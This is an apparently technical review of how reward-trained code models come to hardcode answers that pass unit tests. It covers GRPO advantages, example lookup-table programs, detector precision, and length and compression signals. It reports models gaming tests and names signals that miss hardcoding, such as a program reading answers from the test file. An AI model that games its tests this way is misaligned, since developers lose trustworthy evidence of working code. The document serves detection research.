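# Simplicity and literal-based signals for flagging hardcoded solutions in reward-trained code models

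## How test-based rewards lead to hardcoded solutions

Code models are language models that write programs. They are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, an automatic check scores it, and the training algorithm makes programs like the high scorers more likely. The check is usually a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with a known answer. A reward that comes from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward, and its main appeal is that no human has to grade the programs. But unit tests check only a handful of inputs, so a program can pass them without a method that solves the task. A hardcoded solution is a program that does this by containing the answers or reading them from the test file.

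Take a small task: write a function f(n) that counts the prime numbers up to n. The tests are f(10)=4 and f(100)=25. One program that passes them is

```python
return sum(all(i%d for d in range(2,i))for i in range(2,n+1))
```

which goes through every number from 2 to n and counts those with no smaller divisor. Another is

```python
return{10:4,100:25}[n]
```

which is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with their outputs. The first is a general solution, right for every input the task allows. The second crashes on any n except 10 and 100.

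### From task to update

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out the training loop formally. It starts with a problem and a finite set of K unit tests. The model samples a program, and a script runs the program on every test. Each run gives an outcome s, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The pass rate is the average of these outcomes:

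r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

A binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test (r = 1) and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is r, so a program that passes half the tests gets 0.5.

The code for a binary reward can be very short. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs them with the standard Python test tool, and returns 1.0 if the tool exits without an error and 0.0 if it reports a failure or runs past three seconds. The reward depends on nothing else about the program. Real systems add details. The reward in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) is the share of tests passed, minus a penalty for syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Together AI trained the 14-billion-parameter model DeepCoder only on problems with at least five tests, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's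 o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. With more tests, a lookup table takes longer to write but is still possible.

The last step turns rewards into a change in the model. In a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and each program's reward counts only relative to the others:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

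The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and A is the program's advantage. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Li and colleagues trained for 768 steps, sampling 16 programs for each of 64 problems at every step.

### Why the two programs earn the same

Suppose the model writes four programs for the prime-counting task: the general one, the table, and two that fail. With a binary reward, their scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are about +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the table and the general program equally.

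A harder problem makes matters worse. Let the model write 16 programs, of which 15 are real attempts that fail and one is a lookup table that passes. The mean reward is now 1/16, and the table's advantage comes to about 3.9, while each failed attempt gets about −0.26. A lone success gets the largest push the formula can produce for a group of that size, and here the lone success is the hardcoded one. If the model later reaches the point where all 16 programs are tables, every reward is equal, every advantage is zero, and the tests supply no signal that could undo the habit. (*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* deals with tied groups by sampling more programs, from four up to eight, until the rewards differ. That doesn't help if the extra programs are tables too.)

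Pass-rate rewards also give credit to hardcoded programs that pass only some of the tests. A table holding only the entry for 10 passes one test of two and earns 0.5. A program that uses the right method but starts counting at 1 by mistake returns 5 and 26, fails both tests and earns nothing. Li and colleagues found that worse programs can also score higher in real training samples. They looked at groups where no program passed every test and had a judge model (a language model that classifies solutions) sort the programs into near misses and those on the wrong track. The wrong-track group included inefficient programs as well as ones fitted to the tests. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both kinds, the best wrong-track program had a higher pass rate than the best near miss.

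To hardcode a solution, a model needs access to the expected answers. Often they are in the prompt. Training prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) include the assertions that will grade the function, with inputs and expected results. In the multi-turn setup of *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), the model receives a failed test case as feedback and tries again. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2026), a benchmark built to make cheating easy, most of the tests are in a file that the model can open.

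The model also has to write a hardcoded program at least once before training can reinforce it, and many models rarely do. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight models on arithmetic puzzles with an exploitable test script, and only two learned to exploit it. The exploits were edits to the puzzle or the test file, so this result is about cheating in general rather than hardcoding specifically. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models picked up exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for them.

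In Countdown-Code, models cheated more after a small amount of earlier exposure to cheating. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on worked examples, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied reinforcement learning on the puzzles. They tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests (the ones the model could see), the share that a judge model marked as cheating rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. One trained model, asked for a function that computes a single number from a list, wrote a program that returns the right answers for the two lists in the visible tests (6 for 1, 2, 3 and 14 for 1, 4, 9) and 0 for everything else.

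Faulty tests can also lead to hardcoding. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight recent models on nine problems whose tests reject valid answers or contain errors. Without any countermeasure, the models hardcoded solutions in 50 of 360 runs (about 14%). An honest program may be unable to pass these tests, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary problems.

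### Four kinds of program that pass

A program written to solve the task, without hardcoding, can pass the visible tests and still fail held-out ones. Developers therefore can't identify hardcoding just by holding back a test, such as f(20)=8, and treating every program that fails it as hardcoded.

**Hardcoded solutions** return stored answers where the task calls for a computation. The lookup table is one form. A chain of conditions is another:

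```python
if n == 10: return 4
if n == 100: return 25
return 0
```

Each condition here is an input-keyed branch, meaning it selects special behavior for a particular tested input. Gomez counts as hardcoding any lookup that returns a canned value instead of computing a solution, wherever the value came from. Some programs are harder to classify because they mix hardcoding with real computation. Gabor and colleagues found that when Claude hardcoded answers on problems with sound tests, it covered only a small subset of the tests, and in many cases it went on to attempt a real solution.

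**Heuristic solutions** have a real method that is right on many inputs but does not solve the task in general. For the prime counter:

```python
P = (2,3,5,7)
return sum(i in P or all(i%p for p in P) for i in range(2,n+1))
```

This code counts every number not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, plus those four themselves. It is correct for every n up to 120. At 121, which is 11 times 11, it returns 31 instead of 30. We can't tell from the code whether the programmer knew about the limit.

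**Honest programs with a bug** attempt the whole task and get part of it wrong:

```python
return sum(all(i%d for d in range(2,i)) for i in range(2,n))
```

The range stops one short, so the function counts primes below n. Both tests still pass because neither 10 nor 100 is prime, but f(7) returns 3 instead of 4. Khalifa and colleagues describe a real case of this type. A model had to rearrange and lower the numbers in a list so that the first number was 1. Its program never set the first number to 1, but it passed the visible tests because every one happened to include a 1. They did not count the program as cheating, and they generally do not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as proof of cheating.

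Such programs are common enough to distort measurements. EleutherAI measured cheating by the gap between scores from a weak checker and a secure one, and found that many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy attempts. In a larger audit, *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for 4,487 submissions that had passed coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. That figure includes both gamed tests and overlooked cases, so it can't be used as an estimate of hardcoding.

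**Legitimate engineering that stores values** is the remaining case. Suppose the task promises that n will never exceed 100. Then a programmer might reasonably write

```python
P = [2,3,5,7,11,13,17,19,23,29,31,37,41,43,47,
     53,59,61,67,71,73,79,83,89,97]
return bisect_right(P, n)
```

where `bisect_right` finds how many entries in the sorted list are at most n. Nothing here tests for primality. The program is still a general solution, because it is right for every input the task allows, and it is fast. Domain constants look similar: a problem that Li and colleagues discuss asks for products modulo 12345, and any correct program has to get that number from somewhere. So do real edge cases. A line such as `if n < 2: return 0` is sensible in a prime counter, and if the tests include f(1)=0 it has the same shape as a branch written to satisfy that test.

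This last group makes flagging hard because a stored value is not suspicious in itself, and the code alone may not show whether it belongs there. If the task in the example allowed only two inputs, 10 and 100, the same two-entry table would be a general solution. The two cases differ in how the stored values relate to the task description, and a detector that reads only the program cannot check this.

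### Four signals, and how to score them

All the signals that researchers and developers have proposed rely on the finished program, and some also use the tests or the task description.

- Program length, in characters, tokens or compressed bytes, might set apart code that stores answers from code that computes them, though in the prime example the table is the shorter program.
- Literals, which are values written directly in source code, can be compared with the expected outputs in the tests: 4 and 25 both appear in the table.
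- Input-keyed branches can give a program away by testing for 10 or 100 specifically.
- A judge model can read the program along with the task and decide whether it is legitimate.

Yao and colleagues already use two of these signals in TestJack, whose auditing agent explicitly checks for hardcoded expected values and for special treatment of tested inputs. A flagged submission loses its pass only if it also fails a new test that the reference solution passes.

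Any detector makes two sorts of mistake, and four numbers describe how it performs. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Invented counts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of solutions under review that are hardcoded, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of hardcoded solutions that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate solutions that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are hardcoded, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. Nearly half the solutions the detector flags are therefore legitimate, even though it flags only 4% of legitimate solutions.

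Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the detector stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were hardcoded, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, and precision would drop to roughly 17%. Precision measured on a collection full of cheating is therefore a poor guide to precision in a training run where cheating is rare.

Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5, used as a judge, had a false-positive rate of 1% and missed 16.7% of the true cases, though that was only two of 12.

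How a study defines "false positive" and where it puts heuristic solutions can change such numbers more than the detector does. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a false positive is an incorrect program that passes the tests, which is a failure of the tests rather than of a detector. An honest program with a bug belongs in the legitimate row, but a heuristic solution could go in either row or in one of its own. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

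## Why the shortest passing program can be a hardcoded one

In the prime-counting task, the lookup table is much shorter than the general program, with 22 characters in its return line compared with 61. This is a problem for any detector that treats short code as a sign of a general solution. It is well established in learning theory that, among programs that fit a set of examples, a shorter one is more likely to have captured the rule behind them. The lookup table doesn't contradict this result, which requires far more than two examples.

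### The case for short programs

Hardcoding was a problem for program synthesizers, which write programs from examples of inputs and outputs, long before it was one for code models. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a buggy program returns input + input and must be repaired to fit 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. One repair checks for 2 and returns 4, then checks for 3 and returns 9. The repair we want returns input * input. Because a chain of conditions can fit any set of examples, Lyu and colleagues suggest that requiring small code may push a synthesizer towards programs that generalize. It would in this case, since `return n*n` has 10 characters and the hardcoded repair, written as the lookup table `return{2:4,3:9}[n]`, has 18.

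Choosing the shortest passing program tends to work because there are few short programs, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit many examples by chance. A program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^m. If programs use an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, there are at most |Σ|^L programs of length L. The chance that at least one of them is wrong on a share ε or more of inputs and still passes every test is at most |Σ|^L × (1 − ε)^m. Although |Σ|^L is huge, it is fixed for a given L, so this bound approaches zero as the number of tests grows.

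Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give the resulting bound for a search that tries programs from the shortest upwards and returns the first that fits all m examples. If some program of length L computes the target, then with probability at least 1 − δ the search returns a program with

error ≤ [L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)] / m

where the error is the share of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, on which the program is wrong. A short target needs few examples and a long one needs many.

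Experiments mostly support the preference for shorter programs too. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports how often programs that passed all their training examples generalized perfectly, averaged over 18 problems. The rate was 79.9% for all such programs, 84.3% for the final, simplified program of each run, and 100% for runs that reached the minimal program size. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) generates programs to predict how an agent will behave. Shorter programs tended to predict more accurately in both test environments, even though the method did not score programs on length.

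Some researchers deliberately favor shorter programs. *CodeIt* (2024) works on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a transformation from a few pairs of colored grids. When several programs do equally well on these demonstration pairs, *CodeIt* prioritizes the shorter one. The SyGuS competition for synthesis tools awards an extra point for the smallest program on each problem, according to *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020). That paper says program size reflects unnecessary operations and case splitting that overfits to the examples. Its synthesizer, Probe, averaged 100% accuracy on unseen inputs across nine problems, compared with 68.1% for CVC4, a rival synthesizer.

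With enough examples, a preference for short programs would remove hardcoding, because a chain of branches keyed to specific inputs gets longer as it covers more examples.

### When the table is shorter

For the prime counter, with L = 61, an alphabet of 128 symbols and δ = 0.05, the bound above puts the error after two tests at no more than 154, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at 308 tests and reaches 5% at about 6,200. Such bounds are pessimistic, and a search may well succeed with far fewer examples. But with two tests, the theory gives no reason to trust the shortest program, and comparing program lengths directly shows why we shouldn't trust it.

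Let the general program have length g. A lookup table has a fixed length a, plus b_i for each test i. With K tests, the table is shorter whenever

a + b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K < g

For the prime counter, counting only the return line, g is 61. The frame `return{}[n]` costs 11 characters, the entry `10:4` costs 4, and `,100:25` with its comma costs 7, which makes 22. Now add tests at n = 20, 30 and so on up to 80:

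| Tests | Entry added | Length of table | Length of general line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (10:4 and 100:25) | 22 | 61 |
| 3 | 20:8 | 27 | 61 |
| 4 | 30:10 | 33 | 61 |
| 5 | 40:12 | 39 | 61 |
| 6 | 50:15 | 45 | 61 |
| 7 | 60:17 | 51 | 61 |
| 8 | 70:19 | 57 | 61 |
| 9 | 80:22 | 63 | 61 |

The table is shorter than the other program for up to eight tests and longer from the ninth. Together AI required at least five tests for each of DeepCoder's training problems. With five tests, the table would be 39 characters long, which is still much shorter.

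The size of the outputs can move the crossover a long way. Suppose the function had to return the primes themselves instead of counting them. The general line would barely change, at 62 characters:

```python
return[i for i in range(2,n+1)if all(i%d for d in range(2,i))]
```

But the list of the 25 primes up to 100 takes 72 characters with its commas and brackets, so that one test would make a table longer than the general program. With a harder rule, the table can stay shorter for more tests. If the shortest general program had 600 characters and each test still added about six to the table, the table would be shorter until nearly 100 tests. Unfortunately, hard problems are also the ones where a model is most likely to find nothing better than a table. Length also depends on the language and its libraries. With SymPy, a mathematics library that has a prime-counting function, the general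 line is `return primepi(n)`. It has 17 characters, not counting the import, and is shorter than even the two-test table.

The organizers of the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship used the crossover deliberately. Entrants had to write the shortest Python programs that solve 400 ARC puzzles, which typically come with only three to five example pairs each. Moffitt (2025) writes in *ARC-GEN* that experience with similar contests led the organizers to expect many entries with outputs hardcoded as large integers, sparse lists or compressed strings. So they generated hundreds more examples per puzzle, 100,000 in all, and required every entry to get all of them right. This left g in the inequality unchanged but made the sum of the b_i very large. Moffitt concedes that hardcoding might still be possible but thinks such programs would be too long to compete.

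That remedy fails when every test expects the same value, because the program then doesn't have to store the inputs, and each b_i is zero. Suppose the prime counter had only the tests f(0)=0 and f(1)=0. Then `return 0` passes in eight characters, and it would still pass however many tests with the answer 0 were added. Only a test with a different answer would make it fail. Yes-or-no problems are the obvious place for all the tests to share an answer by accident.

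*X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual review of 700 programs that a reinforcement-trained model wrote for 175 competitive programming problems. Fifty-six programs hardcoded sample inputs and outputs, and four returned a constant or some other degenerate guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests.

A program can also get shorter by leaving something out. Lyu and colleagues point out that if a test only requires that no exception occurs, an automatic repair may delete the code that raises the exception. The repaired program is shorter and passes the test, even though it is worse than the original.

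### Short programs with the wrong rule

The two-entry table is not even the shortest program that passes the two prime-counting tests. This one has 16 characters:

```python
return n*7//30+2
```

The program computes a line through two points and contains no stored answers or branches. It returns 4 for 10 and 25 for 100, but for 20 it returns 6, when the right answer is 8.

More tests would get rid of this program, but they have to be the right tests. All nine inputs in the table above are multiples of 10, so none is prime, and the buggy program from earlier, which counts primes below n, passes all nine. At nine tests, the hardcoded table is longer than the general program, but the buggy program is the shortest of the three, at 59 characters in the same compact style. The counting argument depends on tests being drawn at random from the inputs that matter, and people who write tests by hand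 rarely choose them that way.

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in a language that fit the given examples but do not meet the specification. If this number is zero, a synthesizer can't overfit, because every program that fits the examples is correct. They prove that making the language richer never lowers the number. They also prove that for any number of examples short of the full set of inputs, a rich enough language has some solvable problem where at least one wrong program fits, whichever examples are chosen. If a language can express every function from the inputs to the outputs, then for any given synthesizer, some problem requires every input as an example. Python can express every such function when the set of inputs is finite, since a lookup table can represent any of them.

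Padhi and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 180 benchmark problems, using six languages of increasing richness. They counted the rounds needed by a synthesizer that proposes a program, receives a counterexample if it is wrong, and tries again. In 67% of the cases where a richer language slowed the synthesizer, the number of rounds stayed the same, so the delay came mainly from having more programs to search. In 27%, the synthesizer needed more rounds, which is the sign of overfitting. On one problem, the count rose from 19 rounds in a simple language to 88 in the richest.

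In *SYNGUAR*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) add examples one at a time to a task that requires finding the first four words in a string and putting commas between them. The programming language they use can join text, cut out substrings and change case, but it has no conditions, so a lookup table is impossible, yet the synthesizer still overfits. In the first two examples, the first word has two characters, and the program it returns takes the first two characters of the string instead of looking for the end of the word. The synthesizer still overfits after nine examples.

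This is less surprising given how many programs still fit the examples. About 10^42 programs in the language fit after one example, 304,128 after four, 144 after nine, and 18 after twelve. After twelve, the method needs another 137 examples, or 149 in total, to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence. Over 16 tasks of this kind, the synthesizer found the correct program in 176 of 512 runs with four random examples, and in 481 when it kept collecting examples until the guarantee held.

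Program length would have helped little in the comma task, because the correct program and the one fitted to two examples both join four substrings with three commas. They differ in how they locate the substrings. Wang and colleagues do find that simplicity helps in a second synthesizer, whose language allows conditions. For targets that need no condition, a guarantee required between 141 and 419 examples if the synthesizer chose a program without conditions. Choosing a program with one condition raised that requirement by about 1,166 examples on average. Each branch that a language permits gives a program another way to fit the examples by accident, and more examples are needed to rule those fits out.

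So a preference for short programs does eventually work. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*, study when a synthesizer is sure to generalize given enough examples. Their condition is that the program it returns may grow polynomially with the size of the target program, but must grow more slowly than the number of examples. A lookup table fails this condition because it gains an entry with every new example. They prove that always returning the smallest program that fits the examples meets the condition, and that picking at random among the programs that fit does not.

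However, preferring small parts does not guarantee a small program. Ji and colleagues show this with Eusolver, a synthesizer that collects small expressions, each right on some of the examples, and then joins them with conditions. Suppose the target is x + 1 on the inputs 1 to n, and the available expressions are x + 1 and the constants 2 to n + 1. Each constant is smaller than x + 1, and Eusolver tries small expressions first, so for every input it finds a constant that works before it reaches x + 1. When all n inputs are among the examples, it returns all n constants with conditions to select them. This is a lookup table, about as large as the program could be even though each piece is as small as possible. On a real task, finding the largest sum of any consecutive run of numbers in a list, Eusolver needed 393 examples to reach the correct program. A synthesizer that Ji and colleagues built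 to limit both the number and size of the pieces needed 10.

### Putting length into the reward

A developer who accepts the case for short programs might add length to the training reward. There is a precedent in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018), which used reinforcement learning to write programs in a minimal language called BF and included a length bonus to encourage simpler code. In its plainest form, the reward for a program p is

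R = pass(p) − λL(p)

where pass(p) is the binary reward of 1 or 0, L(p) is the program's length, and λ sets the price per character.

If two programs pass, the first term is the same for both, so the shorter one scores higher for any positive λ. With λ = 0.001 and two tests, the prime table scores 0.978 and the general program scores 0.939. With nine tests, the table's score drops to 0.937, just below the general program's unchanged 0.939.

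Even a tiny λ can strongly favor tables under GRPO, the algorithm that scores each program relative to its group. Suppose a group contains two tables and two general programs, and all four pass. Their rewards then differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the tables an advantage of about +1 and the general programs about −1. The result is the same at λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, because λ cancels out as long as the reward differences stay well above the small constant ε in the denominator. The effect is mild in a mixed group: with one table, one general program and two failed attempts of 61 characters, the table gets an advantage of about 1.04 and the general program about 0.96. As the model improves and more groups pass completely, length has more influence on the advantages. Whether this would lead a real model to write more tables has to be tested.

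Often the model can't find the general program, so the table is compared only with programs that fail. A failed attempt of length f earns −λf and a table of length t earns 1 − λt, so the table earns more when λ(t − f) is less than 1. At λ = 0.001, the table could be almost 1,000 characters longer than the failed attempt and still earn more. In the earlier group of 15 failed attempts and one table, the table's advantage is still about 3.9. Adding tests until the table is longer than the general program doesn't help here, because the general program isn't in the group.

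Raising the length penalty λ enough to deter a hardcoded table can also deter the general program. For the nine-test table of 63 characters to score below a failed attempt of 61, λ would have to exceed 0.5. The general program would then score less than −29, while `return 0`, which fails all nine tests, would score about −4, so training would teach the model to write almost nothing. A heavier penalty works better against a very long table. A table of 500 characters scores below the same failed attempt once λ passes roughly 0.0023, and a general program of 61 characters still scores 0.86 at that λ. But if the problem is hard and the general program needs 600 characters, it scores about −0.37, which is also below `return 0`.

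A length penalty does help with programs that already contain the rule. Adding the line `if n==10:return 4` to the start of the general prime counter doesn't change its output but makes it 18 characters longer, counting the line break, so any positive λ favors the version without it. The one program of the 60 in *X-Coder* that passed its hidden tests was of this kind. It had a correct general algorithm and leftover hardcoded samples that had no effect.

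The same goes for a program that is nearly right. If the tests also include f(7)=4, the buggy prime counter fails. The model could patch it with `if n==7:return 4`, which adds 17 characters including the line break, or change `n` to `n+1` in the range, which adds two. Both versions pass, and here the shorter one is also the correct one.

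## Length and compressibility as warning signs

A hardcoded program can be short because it leaves out the method, or long because it repeats a similar condition for every test. A developer who uses size as a warning sign therefore has to decide whether short or long programs are suspicious, which depends partly on how the detector measures size.

Six measures are easy to compute: characters, tokens, syntax-tree nodes, compressed size, the ratio of compressed to raw size, and the extra bytes a program adds when compressed together with its test file. None has been tested on hardcoded solutions from reward-trained models, so the evidence comes from related measures applied to other kinds of incorrect programs.

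### Six measures of the same programs

The prime counter's nine tests use the inputs 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The table below compares the general program with a nine-entry lookup table, a chain of nine lines such as `if n==10:return 4`, and the constant `return 0`, which fails these tests but would pass a set in which every answer is 0.

| Program | Characters | Tokens | Syntax nodes | Bytes after gzip | Ratio |
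|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 3.5 |
| Lookup table | 63 | 41 | 22 | about 75 | 1.2 |
| Chain of conditions | 169 | 63 | 54 | about 85 | 0.5 |
| General program | 61 | 30 | 24 | 69 | 1.1 |

A character count includes spaces and comments. By this measure the constant is suspiciously short and the chain suspiciously long, but the lookup table is only two characters longer than the general program. Long variable names or a few comments would easily outweigh that difference.

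Tokens are the names, numbers, operators and brackets that Python splits source code into. Counting them ignores spacing and comments, and by this count the lookup table is clearly larger than the general program. Syntax-tree nodes are the statements, expressions and loop clauses that remain once Python has parsed the code. Counting nodes also leaves out commas and brackets, which makes the lookup table the smaller of the two. A table becomes larger than the general program at seven tests when measured in tokens, nine in characters and eleven in nodes.

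Token and node counts treat a literal as one unit however long it is, so a program could pack a thousand answers into one enormous integer or string and add only a single node. A character count would catch this. A count of language-model tokens would also catch it to some extent, because a model's tokenizer breaks long numbers into pieces.

Compressed size is the number of bytes left after a general-purpose compressor such as gzip has processed the source. Gzip replaces repeated strings of three or more bytes with pointers to earlier copies, then gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Each new line in the chain adds 19 characters but only about six compressed bytes, since nearly all of it repeats the line above. Each new entry in the lookup table adds six characters and about five compressed bytes. Compression thus removes most of the difference between the chain and the table, leaving mostly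 the stored answers. This makes compressed size more useful to a detector than character count. With nine tests, though, the general program compresses to almost the same size as the other two. With a hundred tests, both hardcoded programs would take several hundred bytes, and the general program would still take 69.

The ratio divides compressed size by raw size, so it measures repetitiveness rather than size. Hardcoding can raise or lower it. A long chain compresses well and gets a low ratio. A long table of irregular values compresses badly. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information but takes up 8 bits in a text file, so no compressor can be expected to shrink a run of such digits below about 42% of its size. If the program stores its answers as a packed base-64 string, the limit is 75%. In the small example, the general program's ratio falls between those of the chain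 and the lookup table, so a single cutoff can't separate it from both. A developer could flag both extremes, but that would also flag a legitimate program with a large table of constants.

The last measure asks how much of the program is already in the tests. If C is compressed size, it is

extra bytes = C(tests + program) − C(tests)

When gzip compresses a hardcoded program together with its test file, a 40-character string copied from the tests adds only a few bytes, because gzip can point back to the original. A general program shares little with the tests except the function's name and some common syntax, so it adds nearly its full compressed size. But a short program adds few bytes even if it copies nothing, so it is more useful to compare the extra bytes with the size of the program compressed alone.

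This measure is the only one of the six that uses the tests, but it works poorly on the prime counter. An answer such as 4 or 25 is too short for gzip to match, and the table has `10:4` where a test might have `f(10)==4`. The chain has the same problem. Gzip also finds matches only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it can miss answers in a long test file. A program that opens the test file and reads the answers while running doesn't contain them, so all of these measures score it like ordinary short code.

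### Compressing very short code

Gzip adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to whatever it compresses, which is why `return 0` grows from 8 bytes to 28. The bigger problem is that compressors save space by finding repetition, and a one-line function contains hardly any. Gzip finds two repeated strings in the general prime counter, `for ` and ` in range(2,`, but the compressed file is still larger than the source. For programs this small, the compression ratio mostly reflects their length.

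Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Kolmogorov Test*, measured how input length affects compression of audio, text, DNA and synthetic sequences. Gzip's output averaged 98.8% of the original size for inputs of 128 elements, and 64.7% when it compressed a full megabyte at once. The figure fell from 125% to 90.3% for one audio format, and from 78.2% to 35.7% for text.

A language model can compress short inputs better because it has already learned what typical sequences look like. If the model gives the next symbol probability p, an ideal encoding uses −log₂ p bits for it, so predictable symbols need few bits. With this method, the average compression ratio at 128 elements was 59.4%, not counting the size of the model. For code, summing −log₂ p over all tokens gives a compressed size that doesn't depend on repetition within the program.

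The main experiment used compression differently. Models had to write the shortest Python program that produces a given sequence. The length of the shortest possible program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this in general, but the length of any program that produces the sequence is an upper limit.

Accuracy in this test measures only whether a program's output matches the sequence, so a program that merely prints the data counts as correct. Precision (not the precision of a detector) is the compressed size of a correct program divided by the gzipped size of the data, so lower is better. Yoran and colleagues include a baseline that returns the sequence unchanged. It scores 1 on both by definition, which means full accuracy but no compression beyond gzip. A Python program that copies the data usually scores worse than 1 on precision because it also contains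 brackets and variable names.

On one audio format, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 83.8% and a precision score of 1.33, and all 25 of its correct programs that the researchers inspected repeated the input. Across natural data, more than 95% of the inspected correct programs were repetitions, compared with only 20% on synthetic sequences, which have patterns by design. A model trained specifically on such sequences reached a precision score of 0.56, so length did distinguish finding a pattern from copying the data.

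This is encouraging for length as a signal, but the sequence in this task is the whole specification, whereas unit tests cover only some inputs. A program that prints the sequence is therefore correct, and if the sequence has no pattern, no program can do better than printing it. The shortest program that passes a set of unit tests can be wrong on the inputs they don't cover.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the programs. Programs from one trained model took up 5.26 times as much space as the data when saved as plain text, but 0.59 times as much after gzip, so the same programs counted as compression only when gzipped.

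### Are wrong programs shorter?

*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* provides a direct look at what a reward for short code produces. It added a bonus of

1 − |P| / M

to the test reward, where |P| is the program's length and M is the maximum allowed. The main test reward was scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1, so the bonus was far from negligible. Most tasks had 16 test cases, and the search found programs for 17 tasks.

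Only some of these short programs generalized. The one that measures the length of its input is nine characters long and contains a real counting loop. The program for a task called cascade is correct only for inputs of up to six elements. The researchers had to inspect the code by hand to find the overfitted programs.

They also ran the search without the bonus for short code, on programs fixed at 100 characters. Averaged over 26 tasks, 13.0 of 25 runs passed the training cases, but only 5.7 also passed the held-out ones. They don't report matching held-out rates for the runs with the bonus, so we can't tell whether rewarding short code reduced overfitting or just produced shorter overfitted programs.

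In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, overfitting made programs longer. One task was to count the steps in a Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number x with 3x + 1 until it reaches 1. A basic search that accepted every small improvement collected special cases that each returned a fixed output for one input. Its programs became complicated, and their accuracy on new inputs stopped improving. None of its 30 runs solved the task, while a search that waited for larger improvements solved it in 60% of runs. Storing answers one by one takes a lot of code when a task has up to 200 training examples, so a long program would have been a reasonable warning sign in this case.

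Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes and selection, have a way to remove padding before measuring length. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) delete random tokens from a program and check whether its behavior on the training data has changed. *Stepping Stones* cites this work as earlier evidence that simplification helps programs generalize. The method would strip out comments, dead code and unused branches, which make a simple length count unreliable. But it can also remove code that handles untested inputs, such as a line that rejects negative numbers when no test includes one.

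The strongest evidence that mistaken programs are shorter comes from LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They studied wrong answers to the ARC grid puzzles. For each one, they had a language model propose line edits to a program for the correct rule, and kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that the person or model had given. They found such a program for about half of the human errors.

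Measured in lines, the programs that reproduce human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones on ARC's training puzzles and 24.3% shorter on the evaluation puzzles. In one puzzle, the correct program searches through eight rotations and reflections for the one that fits. Two common wrong answers match programs that hardcode a single transformation instead, which makes 14 lines unnecessary.

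LeGris and colleagues note that their procedure favors shorter programs. Edits replace lines in place, and a parser then deletes any code that no longer affects the output, so a program can shrink but not grow. To measure this bias, they ran the same procedure on correct answers. Those control programs were 5.2% shorter on the training puzzles and 2.7% shorter on the evaluation puzzles, which leaves 13.9 and 21.5 percentage points of shortening that the procedure alone doesn't explain. Programs for AI models' errors were also shorter than controls, ranging from 11.9% shorter for Qwen3.5-27B to 29.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort.

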